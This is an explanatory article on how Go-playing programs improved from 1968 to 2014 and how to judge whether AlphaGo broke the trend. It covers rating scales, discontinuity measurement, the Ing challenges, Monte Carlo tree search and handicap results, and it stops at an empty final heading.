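# Go-playing programs before AlphaGo, and whether AlphaGo broke the trend

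## How is strength at Go measured, and what would count as a break in trend?

Go is a board game invented in China more than 2,500 years ago. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 lines by 19, and whoever surrounds more territory wins. In October 2015 AlphaGo, a program from the Google-owned company DeepMind, played Fan Hui in London and won all five games of their formal match. Fan was the European champion and, according to *Learning to Play* (2026), a second-dan professional, which is near the bottom of the professional scale. No program had previously beaten a professional on the full board without a head start. DeepMind announced the result on 27 January 2016 in a scientific paper and in Huang's *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (2016), a message to a mailing list for Go programmers. *Game over?*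 (2016), a report that day by the news agency AFP, named the next opponent as Lee Sedol of South Korea, a ninth-dan professional whom many people ranked among the four best players in the world. AlphaGo beat Lee in Seoul in March 2016, by four games to one.

Before AlphaGo, Go programs had improved over more than forty years from the level of a beginner to that of a strong amateur. AlphaGo was plainly better than all of them. It is harder to settle whether it was better than one would have expected from their rate of improvement, because the answer depends on the unit of strength and on how one extrapolates the earlier trend.

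### Ranks and handicap stones

Go players usually give their strength as a rank. KGS, an online server where people and programs play each other, uses the Japanese version of the scale, which its *Rating System* describes. A beginner is 30 kyu, and the number falls to 1 kyu as the player improves. The next rank is 1 dan, and from there the number rises to 9 dan for the strongest amateurs, though many national associations stop at 7 dan.

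The difference between two amateur ranks also indicates how large a handicap the weaker player needs. That player takes Black and starts with extra stones on the board, each of which makes up for about one rank. KGS gives the example of a 2 dan against a 3 kyu, who are four ranks apart, so four stones should make a good game. Handicaps are convenient for rating weak programs. A program that would always lose to a 6 dan in an even game may still win half its games against that player with nine stones, which puts it about nine ranks lower, at 4 kyu.

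The correspondence is slightly inexact, because White moves first after the handicap stones are placed and so recovers part of the advantage. *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, which plots public games between people and programs from 1989 onwards, therefore counts a handicap of n stones as n − ½. It also assumes that one stone means the same at every level of play. That assumption makes a single graph possible, but win rates do not support it very well.

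Professionals have their own dan scale, from 1 to 9, with much smaller steps. Professional organisations award these ranks as titles, and KGS displays them without calculating them from results. The European Go Federation (EGF) allots 100 points to each amateur rank but only 30 to each professional one. It places a new professional at 2700 points, level with an amateur 7 dan, and a professional 9 dan at 2940. The whole professional scale covers only 2.4 amateur ranks because even a new professional is within a few stones of the best human play. Fan Hui and Lee Sedol were seven professional ranks apart, or about two handicap stones. The actual gap between them was probably larger, because the titles stop at 9 dan and the best players in the world are a good deal stronger than an ordinary 9 dan.

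### The Elo formula

Ranks are coarse, so most technical work on Go programs uses Elo ratings, which Arpad Elo devised for chess. A rating is a number attached to a player, and the difference between two ratings predicts how often the stronger player wins. *AlphaViT* (2024), a paper on a program that plays several board games, writes out the usual formula. If one player's rating is d points above the opponent's, that player's expected score per game is

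E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

with a win counting 1 and a loss 0. Draws count ½, though in Go they hardly ever occur.

| Rating gap d | 10^(−d/400) | Expected score of the stronger player | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.316 | 76% | 3.2 to 1 |
| 230 | 0.266 | 79% | 3.8 to 1 |
| 400 | 0.100 | 91% | 10 to 1 |

After a series of games, the rating changes by K × (actual score − expected score), where the constant K sets how quickly ratings react. *AlphaViT* uses K = 8. A player who plays ten games against someone 200 points weaker should score about 7.6, so winning nine of them would raise the player's rating by roughly 11 points.

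Adding rating points multiplies the odds of winning. If A beats B in 80% of games, or odds of 4 to 1, and B beats C equally often, the formula gives A odds of 16 to 1 against C, or 94.1%. Labelle (2016), in *Elo Win Probability Calculator*, points out that Elo's original version, which used the normal distribution, gives 95.4% for the same case, and that there is no agreement on which curve is right. The difference is small over two steps but grows over a long chain. Ratings for programs often depend on long chains, because direct games between a top program and a beginner's program show only that one of them always wins.

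The formula predicts results reasonably well within a group of players who often play each other. On a Go forum, emeraldemon (2015) used the ratings of two leading Japanese professionals, Iyama Yuta (2472) and Yamashita Keigo (2368), to calculate that Iyama had a 64.5% chance of winning a game between them. Other members found that Iyama had won 61% of all his games against Yamashita and 69% of those since 2012.

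Elo does less well when one player's style works especially well against another's. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) examined results among AlphaGo variants and Zen, a strong earlier program. A variant built on AlphaGo's value network (which estimates the chance of winning from a position) beat a variant built on its policy network (which proposes moves) in 70% of games. The policy variant beat Zen in every game, but Zen beat the value variant in 60% of games. No single number per player can represent a cycle like this, and the fitted Elo ratings predicted the wrong winner in two of the three pairings. A rating based on games against only one or two opponents is therefore somewhat suspect, even if there were many games.

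### How many Elo points make a rank?

Comparing a program's Elo rating with a human rank requires a conversion rate. The usual one is 230 Elo points per amateur dan rank, which means that the stronger of two players one rank apart wins 79% of the time. It comes from a caption in the *Nature* paper that announced AlphaGo, which cites KGS as the source. The KGS system implies a similar figure for strong players. KGS's *Rating System Math* gives A's chance of beating B as 1 / (1 + e^(k(B − A))), where A and B are the players' ranks and k depends on their strength. This is the Elo formula in other units, with one rank equal to about 174 × k Elo points. Labelle puts the KGS values at 226 points per rank from 2 dan upwards and 148 from 5 kyu downwards, which correspond to k values of about 1.3 and 0.85.

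Other sources give quite different rates. Labelle collected several of the rates below, and the European figures follow from the win-probability formula that the EGF has used since 2021.

| Basis | Elo per rank or stone | Stronger player wins | Ranks in 1,000 Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| EGF formula, 1 dan against 2 dan | 106 | 65% | 9.4 |
| KGS, 5 kyu and weaker | 148 | 70% | 6.8 |
| AlphaGo paper, axis of the same figure | about 160 | 72% | 6.3 |
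| EGF formula, 6 dan against 7 dan | 187 | 75% | 5.3 |
| KGS, 2 dan and stronger | 226 | 79% | 4.4 |
| AlphaGo paper, caption | 230 | 79% | 4.3 |
| American Go Association | about 270 | 83% | 3.7 |
| Professional games, from the effect of komi | about 302 | 85% | 3.3 |

Komi, in the last row, is the number of points White receives to compensate for moving second. In professional games, one more point of komi shifts the win rate by about 3.1%. Labelle assumes a stone is worth 14 points and makes what he calls a bold extrapolation from there.

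Much of the spread arises because strong players hold on to a small lead more reliably than weak ones, so one stone decides more of their games. Between two players who never made a mistake, a single stone would decide every game, and its value in Elo would be infinite. Labelle also mentions a common guess that perfect play is only about three ranks above the top professionals. If that is roughly right, the rank scale ends not far above the best humans, but Elo ratings can still rise by hundreds of points within those few ranks.

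For programs at dan level on KGS, 230 Elo points per rank is a reasonable conversion. It is too high for programs in the kyu ranks, so it understates how many ranks they climbed for each Elo point they gained.

### Ratings without a common zero

The Elo formula uses only the difference between two ratings. Adding 1,000 points to every rating in a list changes no predictions, so whoever runs the list can choose where it starts. *Giraffe* (2015), a paper on a chess program, notes that ratings are therefore comparable only within one pool of players. It adds that even in chess, people and computers had played too few official games against each other to connect the two pools accurately. Go has at least three pools that matter for AlphaGo.

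On KGS, people and programs play in the same pool. The server sets its scale using anchors, who are regular players of stable strength, and shifts all ranks until the anchors' average matches its assigned value. KGS's *Anchors* explains that the scale is not meant to match European or American ranks. KGS keeps the anchors' names secret. They used to be public, but anchors who knew that the system depended on their games began to play fewer rated games and to save them for their better days.

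The Computer Go Server (CGOS) is for programs only. Its reference point is GNU Go, a free program of modest strength, which Yamashita (2020) lists at 1800 in *CGOS max rating graph*. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) estimates the same program's rating on the European scale at about 1050. Ratings within CGOS have also moved. Yamashita once had to raise one strong program's rating from 3102 to 3670 because two methods of calculating ratings from the server's games disagreed by 568 points. In *CGOS rating has drifted a lot*, Coulom (2021) described a new version of his program Crazy Stone that was rated lower than its predecessor of three years earlier, despite winning almost every game against it.

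The third pool consists of lists of professionals. Rémi Coulom (2015), the same programmer, launched the website Go Ratings in July 2015, with ratings calculated from published game records. Lee Sedol was rated 2590 and Ke Jie, soon to be the world's top player, 2665. Two years later Ke was rated 3658, according to a post in the forum thread *Shin Jinseo*. It is much more likely that the list's zero point had moved by something like a thousand points than that Ke had improved enough to beat his 2015 self in more than 99% of games. A program's rating can therefore be compared with Lee Sedol's only if both come from the same edition of the list.

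Players who appear in two rating pools can link them, but only roughly. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* estimated the rating of AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, on the professional scale. The estimate was 3174 with GNU Go as the link, and 3419 with Pachi, another free program, placed at the top of its plausible range. The 245-point difference, about one amateur rank, comes entirely from the choice of link.

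### Measuring a break in years

In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the pace of technological change, defines a break in trend, or discontinuity, as a single advance that lifts some measure substantially above the level expected from past progress. Its size is the number of years that progress at the earlier rate would have needed to produce the same improvement. The group's *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) treats 10 to 100 years as moderate and 100 years or more as large. According to *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, the group singled out the Elo ratings of Go programs, adjusted for hardware, as a particularly important case to check.

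The size of a discontinuity, in years, is the improvement since the last record divided by the earlier yearly rate, minus the years that actually passed. In the group's example, a measure has been rising by 2 units a year, stood at 600 five years ago and now reaches 800. The 200-unit gain equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate but took five years, so the discontinuity is 95 years. Subtracting the elapsed time matters for Go because its record is sparse. Without that step, a measurement that fell on the old trend line after a decade with no data would count as a ten-year discontinuity.

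AI Impacts leaves out measures that start from zero, since any first success would then count as infinitely many years of progress. This excludes counting the professionals a program had beaten on the full board without handicap. That count went from zero to one in October 2015, which doesn't show how far AlphaGo was ahead of the trend. Ratings are more informative. The Swedish Chess Computer Association has rated chess programs since 1984, and AI Impacts found no jump worth more than ten years of progress in those ratings up to 2018. A jump in 2007 was worth a little over five years.

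The difficult part is choosing the earlier rate. Here is an invented record of the best program's rating:

| Year | Best rating | Points per year since the previous entry |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1000 | – |
| 15 | 1200 | 13 |
| 17 | 1360 | 80 |
| 20 | 1600 | 80 |
| 21 | 2080 | 480 |

The last program gained 480 points in one year. Over the first 20 years, ratings rose by 600 points, or 30 a year. At that rate, 480 points would take 16 years. Subtracting the one year that passed leaves a discontinuity of 15 years, which counts as moderate. But from year 15 onwards, ratings were rising by 80 points a year. At that rate, 480 points would take six years, so the discontinuity is only five years, which is below the threshold.

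AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives rules of thumb for this. The researchers usually assume linear or exponential growth and take the average rate between the start and end of their chosen period. They accept a faster pace as a new trend once it has lasted for more than one surprising data point. In the invented record, that would favour the recent rate, and so the answer of five years. Choosing the period is still a judgement, so the group reserves the word "robust" for cases where the new point is clearly outside any plausible continuation of the old trend.

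Real cases can be far more sensitive to the choice of trend curve than this one. The steamship *Great Eastern* of the 1850s weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) puts it around 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in warship size. But warship size had been growing faster than exponentially, and the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead of a curve that allows for this.

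### A jump or a new pace

The number of years measures only the jump itself, so later progress has to be examined separately. If the invented record goes on to 2160 in year 22 and 2240 in year 23, progress has returned to 80 points a year from a higher starting level, and the jump was a one-off. If it goes on to 2560 and 3040, the yearly rate has risen sixfold, and the program of year 21 was the start of a faster trend. If ratings stay at 2080 until year 26, when the old trend would have reached that level anyway, the jump brought some progress forward but had no lasting effect.

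On many measures, about forty years passed before anyone built a ship larger than the *Great Eastern*. With superconductors, materials that lose all electrical resistance when cold enough, progress sped up instead. The highest temperature at which any known material superconducts had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year when a new compound in 1987 put it 140 years ahead of trend. AI Impacts gives the rate from then on as 5.7 degrees a year. Grace sees this more as a new rate of progress brought by a new technology than as a jump. AlphaGo's successors, and the programs other people built after it, are therefore evidence about what kind of break AlphaGo was.

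The choice between ranks and Elo also affects the slope. Suppose a program climbs one kyu rank a year, and its successor then gains four dan ranks at once. In ranks, that gain equals four years of progress at the earlier pace. In Elo at the KGS rates, the earlier pace was 148 points a year and the gain is 904 points, or about six years of progress. The results differ because a rank is worth more Elo points among strong players than among weak ones.

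## How did programs get from beginner to strong amateur between 1968 and 2014?

Albert Zobrist wrote the first Go program in 1968, as part of a thesis on pattern recognition. The program estimated territory with an influence function, a formula that gives each intersection a number based on the black and white stones near it. In 1983 the best programs were still at about 20 kyu, roughly the level of a novice, and many of them played only on smaller boards. By 1997 the best program could play at about 6 kyu, at least against people who had little experience playing it. Programs reached strong amateur level only after 2006, when programmers adopted a new kind of search that judges a position by playing random games from it.

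### Hand-written knowledge

The leading programs of the 1980s and 1990s relied on Go knowledge that programmers had written in by hand. Among the best known were Handtalk (Chen Zhixing, China), The Many Faces of Go (David Fotland, United States) and GNU Go, a free program that later served as a reference point for ratings. These programs typically used patterns and rules of thumb to pick a handful of candidate moves. *Learning to Play* mentions rules for playing in the corner, connecting stones with a two-point jump and breaking a ladder, a chase that ends in a capture unless a stone stands in its way. The programs then ran small local searches to check whether particular groups could escape capture, and estimated the territory each candidate would bring.

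Handtalk used this approach to win both main international tournaments in 1995, 1996 and 1997. The programs handled many specific situations well but had obvious gaps in their overall play. Most programmers expected to fill those gaps with more and better Go knowledge, since the method that worked in chess had already failed in Go.

### Why the chess method failed

A chess program using minimax search looks ahead to a fixed depth through its own moves and the opponent's replies. It scores each position at the end of the look-ahead, then works backwards, assuming that each side always picks its best move. Alpha-beta search reaches the same decision with less work. If one reply already makes a move worse than an alternative, the program skips the other replies to that move. In the best case, this cuts the number of positions examined to about the square root of the full number.

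A Go program has far more moves to consider than a chess program. *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* (Gelly, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2012) gives about 200 possible moves per turn in Go, against 37 in chess, and about 300 turns per game, against 57. With that many moves per turn, a search six moves deep with ideal pruning covers about 50,000 positions in chess and 8 million in Go.

The bigger problem was probably the lack of a good way to score positions. In chess, counting the pieces gives a usable score. In Go, a player who is behind in territory often has stronger stones elsewhere that will make up for it a hundred moves later. Gelly and colleagues rated the best known scoring formulas at beginner level. These formulas were also slow, because the program had to work out which groups were alive before it could count territory.

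Coulom's *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2006) gives good reason to think that board size was not the only obstacle. On a 9×9 board, Go has fewer legal positions than chess and about as many moves per turn, yet chess methods did not produce a program that could beat experienced players. Coulom adds that a chess program can stop its search at a quiet position, where no capture is pending. Most Go positions are unsettled even when neither side can capture anything, so a Go program has no natural place to stop and count.

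### The Ing challenges

The best record of progress in this period comes from Taiwan. From 1985 to 2000 the Ing Foundation sponsored a yearly computer Go tournament, and the winning program could then play young human opponents for extra prizes. The opponents were usually trainee professionals in their early teens, at around amateur 6 dan. At each handicap, the first program to win two games out of three took a prize, and the next prize required a smaller handicap. The results are on computer-go.info, where Nick Wedd has collected games between people and programs.

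| Year | Program | Handicap stones | Games won by the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | Goliath | 17 | 3 of 3 |
| 1991 | Goliath | 15 | 0 of 3 |
| 1993 | Handtalk | 15 | 1 of 3 |
| 1994 | Go Intellect | 15 | 0 of 3 |
| 1995 | Handtalk | 15 | 2 of 3 |
| 1995 | Handtalk | 13 | 2 of 3 |
| 1996 | Handtalk | 11 | 0 of 3 |
| 1997 | Handtalk | 11 | 2 of 3 |
| 1998 | The Many Faces of Go | 9 | 0 of 3 |
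| 1999 | Go4++ | 9 | 0 of 3 |
| 2000 | Wulu | 9 | 0 of 3 |

Handtalk won 250,000 Taiwanese dollars in 1997, somewhat under US$10,000. The top prize, for winning a best-of-seven match without a handicap, was 40 million Taiwanese dollars, and no program came close to winning it. Some accounts give the 1997 handicap as ten, because the foundation described 11 stones as a handicap of ten moves.

A 6 dan who gives a 6 kyu 11 stones has an even chance of winning. *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* uses these three games as its example. The two wins make it slightly improbable that Handtalk was weaker than 7 kyu, and the loss makes it slightly improbable that it was stronger than 5 kyu. Three games are too few to show much more than that. The opponents also changed, from 5 dans in 1991 to 12-year-old 3 dans in 1993 and youth champions aged nine and ten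 in 1995, so the falling handicaps are an uneven measure of progress.

A bigger problem with these ratings is that a person who studied a knowledge-based program could learn which mistakes it repeated, and then beat it at very large handicaps. Jean-loup Gailly, an amateur 5 kyu, gave Handtalk 17 stones and another leading program, Go++, 20 stones, and won both games. Taken at face value, his win against Handtalk puts it below 20 kyu. But Gailly had spent many games looking for Handtalk's weaknesses, and he used the commercial version, which may have been weaker than the one that played for the prize.

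In 1998 Martin Müller, a 5 dan who had written a Go program, gave The Many Faces of Go a 29-stone handicap. Althoefer reports in *handicap 29 prize* that Müller still won by six points. Althoefer later offered €1,000 for the first program to give the 1998 version 29 stones and win three games out of five. No one had claimed the prize when the offer expired at the end of 2020.

So Handtalk played at about 6 kyu against a strong player who was new to it, and perhaps 15 ranks lower against someone who had prepared for it. The Ing results are closer to the first figure. They are still useful for comparing knowledge-based programs with each other, but they overstate the strength of all these programs.

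After 1997, progress seems to have slowed. Nick Wedd observes in *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* that faster processors had little effect on Go programs between about 2000 and 2006. Chess programs could use the extra speed to look further ahead, but Go programs had no good use for it. This is an expert's impression, not the result of a controlled test, but it fits the other evidence reasonably well. The best programs of this type held a rank of about 6 kyu on KGS, the same level Handtalk had shown in its 1997 games. The public games add little evidence, because The Many Faces of Go played its two, in 2001 and 2005, with a 15-stone handicap, at which Handtalk had already won in 1995.

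### Judging a position by random games

A computer can score a Go position easily only when the game is finished. In 1993 the physicist Bernd Brügmann used this fact in a program for the 9×9 board, which judged a move by playing it and then making random moves for both sides until the game ended. The program did this many times for each possible move and compared the average results. Each random game is called a playout, and averaging over random samples is called the Monte Carlo method.

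Brügmann's program had no knowledge of strategy. It played better than random but worse than the knowledge-based programs, and for ten years most people in the field treated it as a curiosity. In 2003 Bruno Bouzy and Bernard Helmstetter tried playouts again and also got fairly reasonable moves without a scoring formula.

Random games can carry information about a position even though the players are very weak. Gelly and colleagues explain that random play varies the mistakes, so many of them cancel out, whereas a fixed way of playing out a position would repeat the same mistakes every time. The average result also shows how easy a position is to win when both sides make mistakes, as real players do.

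However, simple averaging is slow, because the error in a win rate shrinks only with the square root of the number of playouts. Coulom estimates in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search in Crazy Stone* that measuring one move's win rate to within a percentage point takes about 10,000 playouts. His program, Crazy Stone, ran 3,700 playouts a second from an empty 19×19 board, according to *Computing Elo Ratings of Move Patterns in the Game of Go* (2007). At that speed, giving 200 moves 10,000 playouts each would take about nine minutes a turn.

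The other defect remains however long the program runs. Suppose a move threatens to capture a large group, and only one of the opponent's 100 possible replies saves it. The threat looks excellent against a random opponent, who finds that reply once in 100 tries, but a competent opponent finds it every time, so the move may have been a waste.

### Monte Carlo tree search, step by step

Coulom's 2006 paper deals with both defects by keeping a tree of moves in memory and using past playouts to decide where to send the next one. The root of the tree is the current position. Each branch is a move, and each node is the position it leads to. In the simplest version, a node stores two numbers: how many playouts have passed through it and how many of them were wins. The program repeats four steps thousands of times:

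1. Selection: starting from the root, the program follows moves down the tree, favouring those with good results so far but sometimes trying others. For the opponent's turns, it favours moves that are good for the opponent.
2. Expansion: when it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, it adds a node for it.
3. Playout: from there, it plays fast, partly random moves for both sides until the game ends.
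4. Backing up: it adds the result to the counts of every node on the path back to the root.

When time runs out, the program usually plays the move with the most playouts, because a higher win rate from only a few playouts may be luck.

In the example of the threatened group, the program soon gives the saving reply its own node. After the reply has worked a few times, selection sends most later playouts through it and the win rate of the original threat falls, so the program finds the refutation without any rule about threats.

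Bouzy had already combined playouts with a tree, but his program permanently dropped poor-looking moves after each stage. A move that looks poor early on can turn out to have a strong follow-up. Crazy Stone gave such moves a smaller share of the playouts, but never zero.

Coulom also studied how to calculate the value passed up the tree from each position. The average over all the position's playouts is too low because it includes bad moves the program tried, while the maximum, the value of the best-looking move, is too high because that move has often been lucky. In tests on the 9×9 board, after 128 playouts, the average was too low by about 3 points of territory and the maximum was too high by 37. Crazy Stone used a mixture that shifted from the average towards the best move's value as playouts accumulated. Many later programs used the plain average, which also shifts towards the best move's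 value because good moves receive a growing share of the playouts.

### The UCT formula, worked by hand

The selection step needs a rule for dividing playouts between moves that look good and moves that the program has hardly tried. Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning* (2006), took one from the study of slot machines. A gambler faces several machines with unknown odds and wants to lose as little as possible while finding out which one pays best. Their method, UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees), treats every position in the tree as a separate gambling problem of this kind. In each position, it selects the move with the highest value of

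w/n + C × √(ln N / n)

Here n is the number of playouts that began with this move, w is the number of those that were wins, and N is the total number of playouts from the position. The first term is the move's win rate. The second is a bonus for uncertainty, which is large for moves with few playouts. The constant C sets the weight of the bonus.

Coulom's slides give an example with three moves and 30 playouts in total. The natural logarithm of 30 is 3.40, and with C = 1 the scores are as follows.

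| Move | Wins / playouts | Win rate | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 / 15 | 0.600 | √(3.40/15) = 0.476 | 1.076 |
| B | 3 / 9 | 0.333 | √(3.40/9) = 0.615 | 0.948 |
| C | 2 / 6 | 0.333 | √(3.40/6) = 0.753 | 1.086 |

The next playout goes to move C, although A has won far more often, because six playouts are too few to rule C out. If C loses this one, its record becomes 2 wins in 7 playouts and its score drops to 0.986, so A is next. If C wins, its score rises to 1.129 and it gets the next playout too. B has the same win rate as C but a lower score, because it has had more playouts. If the constant C in the formula were 0.5, the bonuses would be half as large and the program would have chosen A for this playout.

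Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that UCT's chance of choosing a wrong move at the root approaches zero as the number of playouts grows. They tested it on artificial games, including one with two possible moves on each of 20 turns and another with eight possible moves on each of eight turns. UCT found the right move after examining about as many final positions as alpha-beta search did. Plain Monte Carlo sampling levelled off at a substantial error rate, as the example of the threatened group would lead one to expect.

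The proof has little bearing on Go itself. In the artificial games, the number of playouts UCT needed grew roughly with the square root of the number of possible lines of play, which would mean far too many playouts for 19×19 Go. Someone had to build a Go program to find out whether UCT worked on the moves that matter after a few thousand playouts.

### What MoGo and Crazy Stone added

MoGo, from a group at the University of Paris-Sud, was the first Go program to use UCT. Wang and Gelly describe its main changes in *Modifications of UCT and sequence-like simulations for Monte-Carlo Go*. MoGo counted each playout as a win or a loss, whatever the margin, which gave more reliable results than averaging the points.

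MoGo's playouts were also more sensible. If the opponent's last move threatened an immediate capture, MoGo tried to save the stones. Otherwise it looked at the eight points around that move for one that matched a pattern of three by three intersections. If it found none, it looked for a capture anywhere on the board, and if there was no capture, it played at random. MoGo's judgements became less accurate when Wang and Gelly let it use the same patterns all over the board instead of only near the last move.

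With purely random playouts, an early version of MoGo had a rating of 1647 on the 9×9 version of CGOS, the server for programs. The improved program reached nearly 2200, which means it would win about 96% of games against the early version. Some of that gain came from other improvements.

Another addition shares information between different parts of the tree. Gelly and Silver, in *Combining Online and Offline Knowledge in UCT*, added a quick estimate of each move's value, which Gelly and colleagues later explained with a small example. Only one playout started with a certain black move, and Black lost it. But Black played the same move at some point in nine playouts and won seven of them. In Go, a good point is often still good a few turns later, so the second record is informative. The program combines the two as

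(1 − β) × 0/1 + β × 7/9

where β starts near 1 and shrinks as direct playouts accumulate. With β = 0.9, the move scores 0.70 instead of 0. The idea of counting a move whenever it occurs goes back to Brügmann's 1993 program.

Once MoGo used shared estimates, it played best with C = 0 in the UCT formula, which removed the bonus for uncertainty. Gelly and colleagues suggest that the bonus had become unnecessary because playouts kept updating the estimates for moves that the program hadn't selected. The tree and the playouts were therefore more important to MoGo's strength than the UCT formula.

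MoGo also used patterns to evaluate new moves before searching them. If a pattern suggested that a move was good, the program added it to the tree with some imaginary playouts already recorded, most of them wins. Results from real playouts then gradually outweighed the imaginary ones. Programs were thus using human knowledge again, but the search could now correct it when it was wrong.

Crazy Stone learned its patterns from human games. In a 2007 paper, Coulom treated each move in a game record as a contest in which the player's choice beat every other legal move. He then calculated Elo ratings for features such as local shapes, captures and distance from the previous move. From 652 games on KGS, the program learned to predict 34.9% of strong players' moves. Coulom wrote that choosing the most likely move without any search still made a "terribly weak" player.

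But the predictions were very useful for guiding a search. Crazy Stone used a simplified version in its playouts and the full version to limit the moves it considered in the search tree, which Coulom calls progressive widening. At first, the program considered only the most likely move in a position. It added the second after 40 playouts, the tenth after about 590 and the twentieth after about 17,000. Coulom tested both uses against GNU Go.

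| Board | Patterns in playouts | Progressive widening | Minutes per game | Crazy Stone's wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9×9 | no | no | 1.5 | 38.2% |
| 9×9 | yes | no | 1.5 | 68.2% |
| 9×9 | yes | yes | 1.5 | 90.6% |
| 19×19 | no | no | 32 | 0% |
| 19×19 | yes | no | 32 | 0% |
| 19×19 | yes | yes | 32 | 37.5% |
| 19×19 | yes | yes | 128 | 57.1% |

The basic method was already competitive on the small board, but it lost all 192 games on the full board, and better playouts alone didn't help. Crazy Stone started to win there only after Coulom used learned patterns to narrow the choice of moves. A year earlier, he had written that searching the whole 19×19 board with one tree did not seem reasonable. These results suggest that strong play on the full board needed both the new search and the learned patterns.

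### Why faster computers helped again

The last two rows of that table differ only in thinking time. Quadrupling it raised Crazy Stone's win rate from 37.5% to 57.1%. The 2006 version had shown a similar pattern on the 9×9 board, where it beat GNU Go in 25% of games with 4 minutes per game, 32% with 8 and 36% with 16. Each of those percentages comes from only 100 games, so the smaller differences could be due to chance, but the later result is much clearer. Estimating how many Elo points a doubling of computing power added would take more data than this.

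More playouts help Monte Carlo tree search by making the estimates in the existing tree more accurate and extending the tree along the most promising lines. The search can use any extra time, even a fraction of a second. An alpha-beta program, by contrast, must do several times as much work to look one move deeper everywhere, and if its scoring formula is poor, it will misjudge the deeper positions too.

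It is also fairly easy to spread over many processors, since each can run its own playouts. Gelly and colleagues report that MoGo ran on 800 cores of Huygens, a Dutch supercomputer. A thousand playouts at once help the program less than a thousand in sequence, though, because it can't use the results of earlier playouts to choose later ones. If all the playouts run at once, the program never builds a tree and is back to simple averaging.

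Programs rose quickly through the ranks on KGS after they adopted Monte Carlo methods. The Many Faces of Go had been 6 kyu there before it adopted them. By early 2009, GNU Go, which had won a gold medal at the 2006 Computer Olympiad, was six or seven stones weaker than the best commercial programs. Gelly and colleagues put Zen, a Japanese program, at 4 dan on KGS, within the top 5% of about 30,000 ranked players. In 2011 a version of Zen on a 26-core cluster reached 5 dan there, though in games at 15 seconds per move, which give a human little time to think. Programs therefore gained about ten ranks in the five years after 2006, compared with an average of about one stone a year over three decades (Grace, 2013, *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*).

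### Handicap games against professionals

Professionals began to lose 19×19 handicap games to programs in 2008. In March, Catalin Taranu, a 5 dan professional, beat MoGo at nine stones, although Wedd thought the program had good chances until well into the endgame. MoGo got the first win for a program in August, when it beat Kim Myungwan, an 8 dan professional, at the same handicap.

The table lists some of the wins that followed, from computer-go.info. The last column shows the amateur rank that would make the handicap fair. The rank conversion comes from *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, which puts a 1 dan professional at amateur 6⅓ dan and adds a third of a stone for each further professional rank.

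| Date | Program | Hardware | Professional opponent | Stones | Fair for a program at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 2008 | MoGo | supercomputer | Kim Myungwan, 8 dan | 9 | 1 kyu |
| Dec 2008 | Crazy Stone | 8 cores | Aoba Kaori, 4 dan | 7 | 1 dan |
| Feb 2009 | MoGo | 640 cores | Chou Chun-Hsun, 9 dan | 7 | 2–3 dan |
| Nov 2010 | Zen | cluster of PCs | Aoba Kaori, 4 dan | 6 | 2 dan |
| Aug 2011 | Zen | 26 cores | Hayashi Kozo, 6 dan | 5 | 3–4 dan |
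| Mar 2012 | Zen | 22 cores | Takemiya Masaki, 9 dan | 4 | 5–6 dan |
| Mar 2013 | Crazy Stone | – | Ishida Yoshio, 9 dan | 4 | 5–6 dan |
| Mar 2014 | Crazy Stone | – | Yoda Norimoto, 9 dan | 4 | 5–6 dan |

These are single wins, and the programs also lost many games. When it received seven stones, MoGo lost both its games against Kim in September 2008 and three of its four against Chou in February 2009. Zen lost to Ishida in 2013 and to Yoda in 2014 with four stones, the same handicap at which Crazy Stone beat them. Zen's result against Takemiya is stronger evidence because it won twice, by 11 points with five stones and then by 20 points with four. But Takemiya and Ishida were both in their sixties and well past their best years, so they were probably weaker than a standard 9 dan rating suggests.

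But these games are better evidence than the Ing challenges, because Monte Carlo programs were harder to prepare for. Their moves vary from game to game, so an opponent can't count on them to repeat a mistake. Opponents could still learn something from playing one. At the Taiwan Open in 2009, several opponents split their games with MoGo, and each lost the first game and won the rest.

Large handicaps also made it hard for the new programs to distinguish good moves from bad ones. With nine extra stones on the board, almost every move wins almost every playout, so the win rates barely differ. Programmers later reduced this problem with what Althoefer calls dynamic komi, which changes the score needed to win a playout. The early handicap results may therefore slightly understate how well the programs played in even games.

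The hardware column does not show a steady increase. MoGo needed a supercomputer in 2008, though sources differ on its size. computer-go.info lists 800 nodes with four cores each for the game against Kim, while Gelly and colleagues mention 800 cores without naming a game. Less than four years later, four ordinary PCs were enough for Zen to beat Takemiya at four stones. Much of the progress between those games must have come from better programs.

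On the 9×9 board, programs had come much closer to professionals. MoGo beat Guo Juan, a 5 dan professional, in a fast game in 2007, and Fuego beat Chou Chun-Hsun in an even game in 2009. In August 2009, MoGo won one of three games against Fan Hui, who later lost to AlphaGo. But three professionals beat Zen in all six of their 9×9 games in November 2012.

### Even games against strong amateurs

Games without a handicap against amateurs give the most direct comparison. In December 2010 John Tromp, an amateur 2 dan, settled a bet by beating The Many Faces of Go in four straight games. In January 2012 he played a similar match against Zen, which ran on a single 12-core machine, and lost by three games to one.

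Crazy Stone reached 5 dan on KGS the same month and 6 dan in March 2014. Later in 2014, it played a best-of-five match on KGS against Franz-Josef Dickhut, a German amateur 6 dan, with an hour plus overtime for each side. No stronger player had previously agreed to a serious match against a program on even terms. Crazy Stone won the first game by 1.5 points, and Dickhut won the next three. One win in four corresponds to a gap of about 190 Elo points, or slightly less than one amateur rank. Four games leave a wide margin of error, but the result is roughly consistent with the handicap games. The best programs of 2014 were roughly 5 or 6 dan and still needed about four stones against a top professional.

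## How fast were programs improving, and how good is the record?

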